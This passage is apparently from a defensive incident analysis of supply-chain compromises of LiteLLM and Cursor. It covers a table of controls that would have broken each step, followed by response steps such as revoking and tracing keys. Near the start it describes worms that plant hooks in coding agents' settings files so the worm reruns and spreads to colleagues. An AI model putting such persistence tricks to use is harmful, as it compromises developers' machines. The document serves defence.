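Worms of the Shai-Hulud family and another worm called Miasma used coding agents' settings files to stay on a machine. A hook added to one of these files runs the worm again whenever the developer opens the agent, even after they have deleted the infected package. If the settings file is part of a shared project, the worm can also reach colleagues who download the project and agree to trust it.

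This kind of persistence is easy to miss because security teams looking for malware usually check startup programs and scheduled jobs, and may not know that a coding agent can serve the same purpose.

### What would have broken each link

Nobody has repeated these attacks with better defences in place, so the middle column of the table is a judgement based on how each step worked.

| Link in the chain | Practice that would have broken it, and how sure that is | Cost |
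|---|---|---|
| **LiteLLM, March:** the build installs a poisoned Trivy | Pin the scanner to a reviewed hash. Very likely, since the build would have kept the old version | Someone must update the scanner by hand |
| **LiteLLM, March:** Trivy reads the PyPI token | Run the scanner in a job without publishing rights. Very likely for this token | A more complex build |
| **LiteLLM, October:** a published master key still works | Revoke it on the day of the leak. Almost certain | Short interruption while services receive a new key |
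| **LiteLLM, October:** the agent platform holds the owner's token | Give agents their own account, limited to pull requests. Very likely | Administrators must maintain permissions for each repository |
| **LiteLLM, October:** changed workflows send out two engineers' tokens | Keep personal tokens out of builds. Likely, though an owner's token may open other routes | Each job needs its own narrow credential |
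| **LiteLLM, October:** two stolen tokens trigger and approve the release | Require approval on a physical device. Likely, unless the owner's token could remove the rule | Releases wait for particular people |
| **Cursor:** Fireworks exposes a storage key | Accept the key only from Fireworks' network addresses. Uncertain, since an attacker inside Fireworks could still use it | Changes must be coordinated with the supplier |
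| **Cursor:** shared sessions contain credentials | Delete old sessions and redact the rest. Certain for deleted files, less so for redaction | Less data for training and debugging |
| **Cursor:** old credentials open internal tools | Make credentials expire within weeks. Likely, since most sessions were from 2025 | Programs need automatic renewal |
| **Cursor:** a stolen credential changes the marketplace | Have the editor check the publisher's own signature. Very likely, as the attacker had no access to Anthropic's | Every publisher has to sign, and the editor must reject unsigned extensions |
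| **Both:** users install the release within hours | Wait at least a day before updating. Almost certain for these releases | Security fixes also arrive late, unless users make exceptions |

The easiest control in the table is also among the most reliable. Revoking LiteLLM's master key in May would have taken little time and prevented everything that followed from it. Companies put off such work for fear of breaking things, and that fear has some basis. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*, which covers its gateway but not its Agent Platform, warns that a mistake in the procedure can leave stored credentials unreadable. A team that has practised replacing its keys will hesitate less after a leak.

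Dropping device-bound approval is the most instructive failure, because LiteLLM already had this protection and gave it up for convenience. Customers wanted daily fixes, and relying on a single laptop for approval slowed everyone down. Two or three approved devices held by different people would have removed most of the delay without letting a copied token approve a release.

### Responding to a poisoned release

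A team that learns of a poisoned release first has to find out whether it ran that release. A deployment file that specifies `latest` doesn't identify the image that started, so Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* advises comparing the launch history with the exact identifiers of the bad images. LiteLLM listed the files the malware leaves behind, but warned that a machine without them may still have been infected.

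The team should disconnect affected machines from the network and keep a copy of their disks and logs for the investigation. As with `agent-framework`, it should not uninstall the bad version of LiteLLM with Python's own installer, because that would start the malware again. It should also keep logs on a separate system that the people who make releases can't alter. The LiteLLM attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the release workflow's records, which made the investigation harder.

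The team should rebuild affected machines from a clean copy, which for LiteLLM meant version 1.106.2. On a developer's computer, the team must also check anything it copies over from the old machine, including project folders, Git hooks and the settings files of coding agents. After the Cursor breach, users also had to look for unfamiliar SSH keys, because such a key lets an attacker back in after the extension is removed.

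The team should revoke the old keys immediately, from a computer it trusts, and install new ones only on rebuilt machines. Waiting for the rebuild before revoking may give the attacker hours to use the keys, and the AWS logins stolen through LiteLLM were in use within four and a half hours. Services may be down until the new keys are installed, so it makes sense to start with the keys that can publish software or create other keys, which an attacker could use to continue the chain of compromises.

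The harder task is finding every key that needs revoking. Cursor replaced the credentials it knew about but missed the one for its marketplace. A more reliable method is to work outwards from the first theft. The team lists everything the stolen credential could read, searches those places for other secrets, treats each one as stolen, and repeats the process until it finds no more. For Cursor, this would have led from the storage folder to the credentials in the old sessions, then to the internal tools and any credentials stored in them. A secret scanner can do much of the searching.

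An attacker may have created new access that survives revocation, so the team also has to look for open login sessions, tokens issued since the infection, new user accounts, added SSH keys and changes to build workflows. LiteLLM found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in its deployment. After October, the company began to revoke every token linked to its internal systems and outside suppliers, without trying to work out which ones the attacker had seen. This is more disruptive than revoking only some tokens, but it doesn't depend on a complete list of what was stolen.

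A company may never be told that its credentials were stolen. Hudson Rock found that many of the files stolen in March contained working credentials, such as database passwords, but no company name or email address that could identify the owner. A company that installed a poisoned release should therefore replace its credentials even if nobody contacts it.

If an affected machine could publish software, the team also has to check its own releases. It should compare each package published since the infection with the source code it was meant to contain, and withdraw any that don't match. It should also warn its users quickly, because they will need to go through the same steps.
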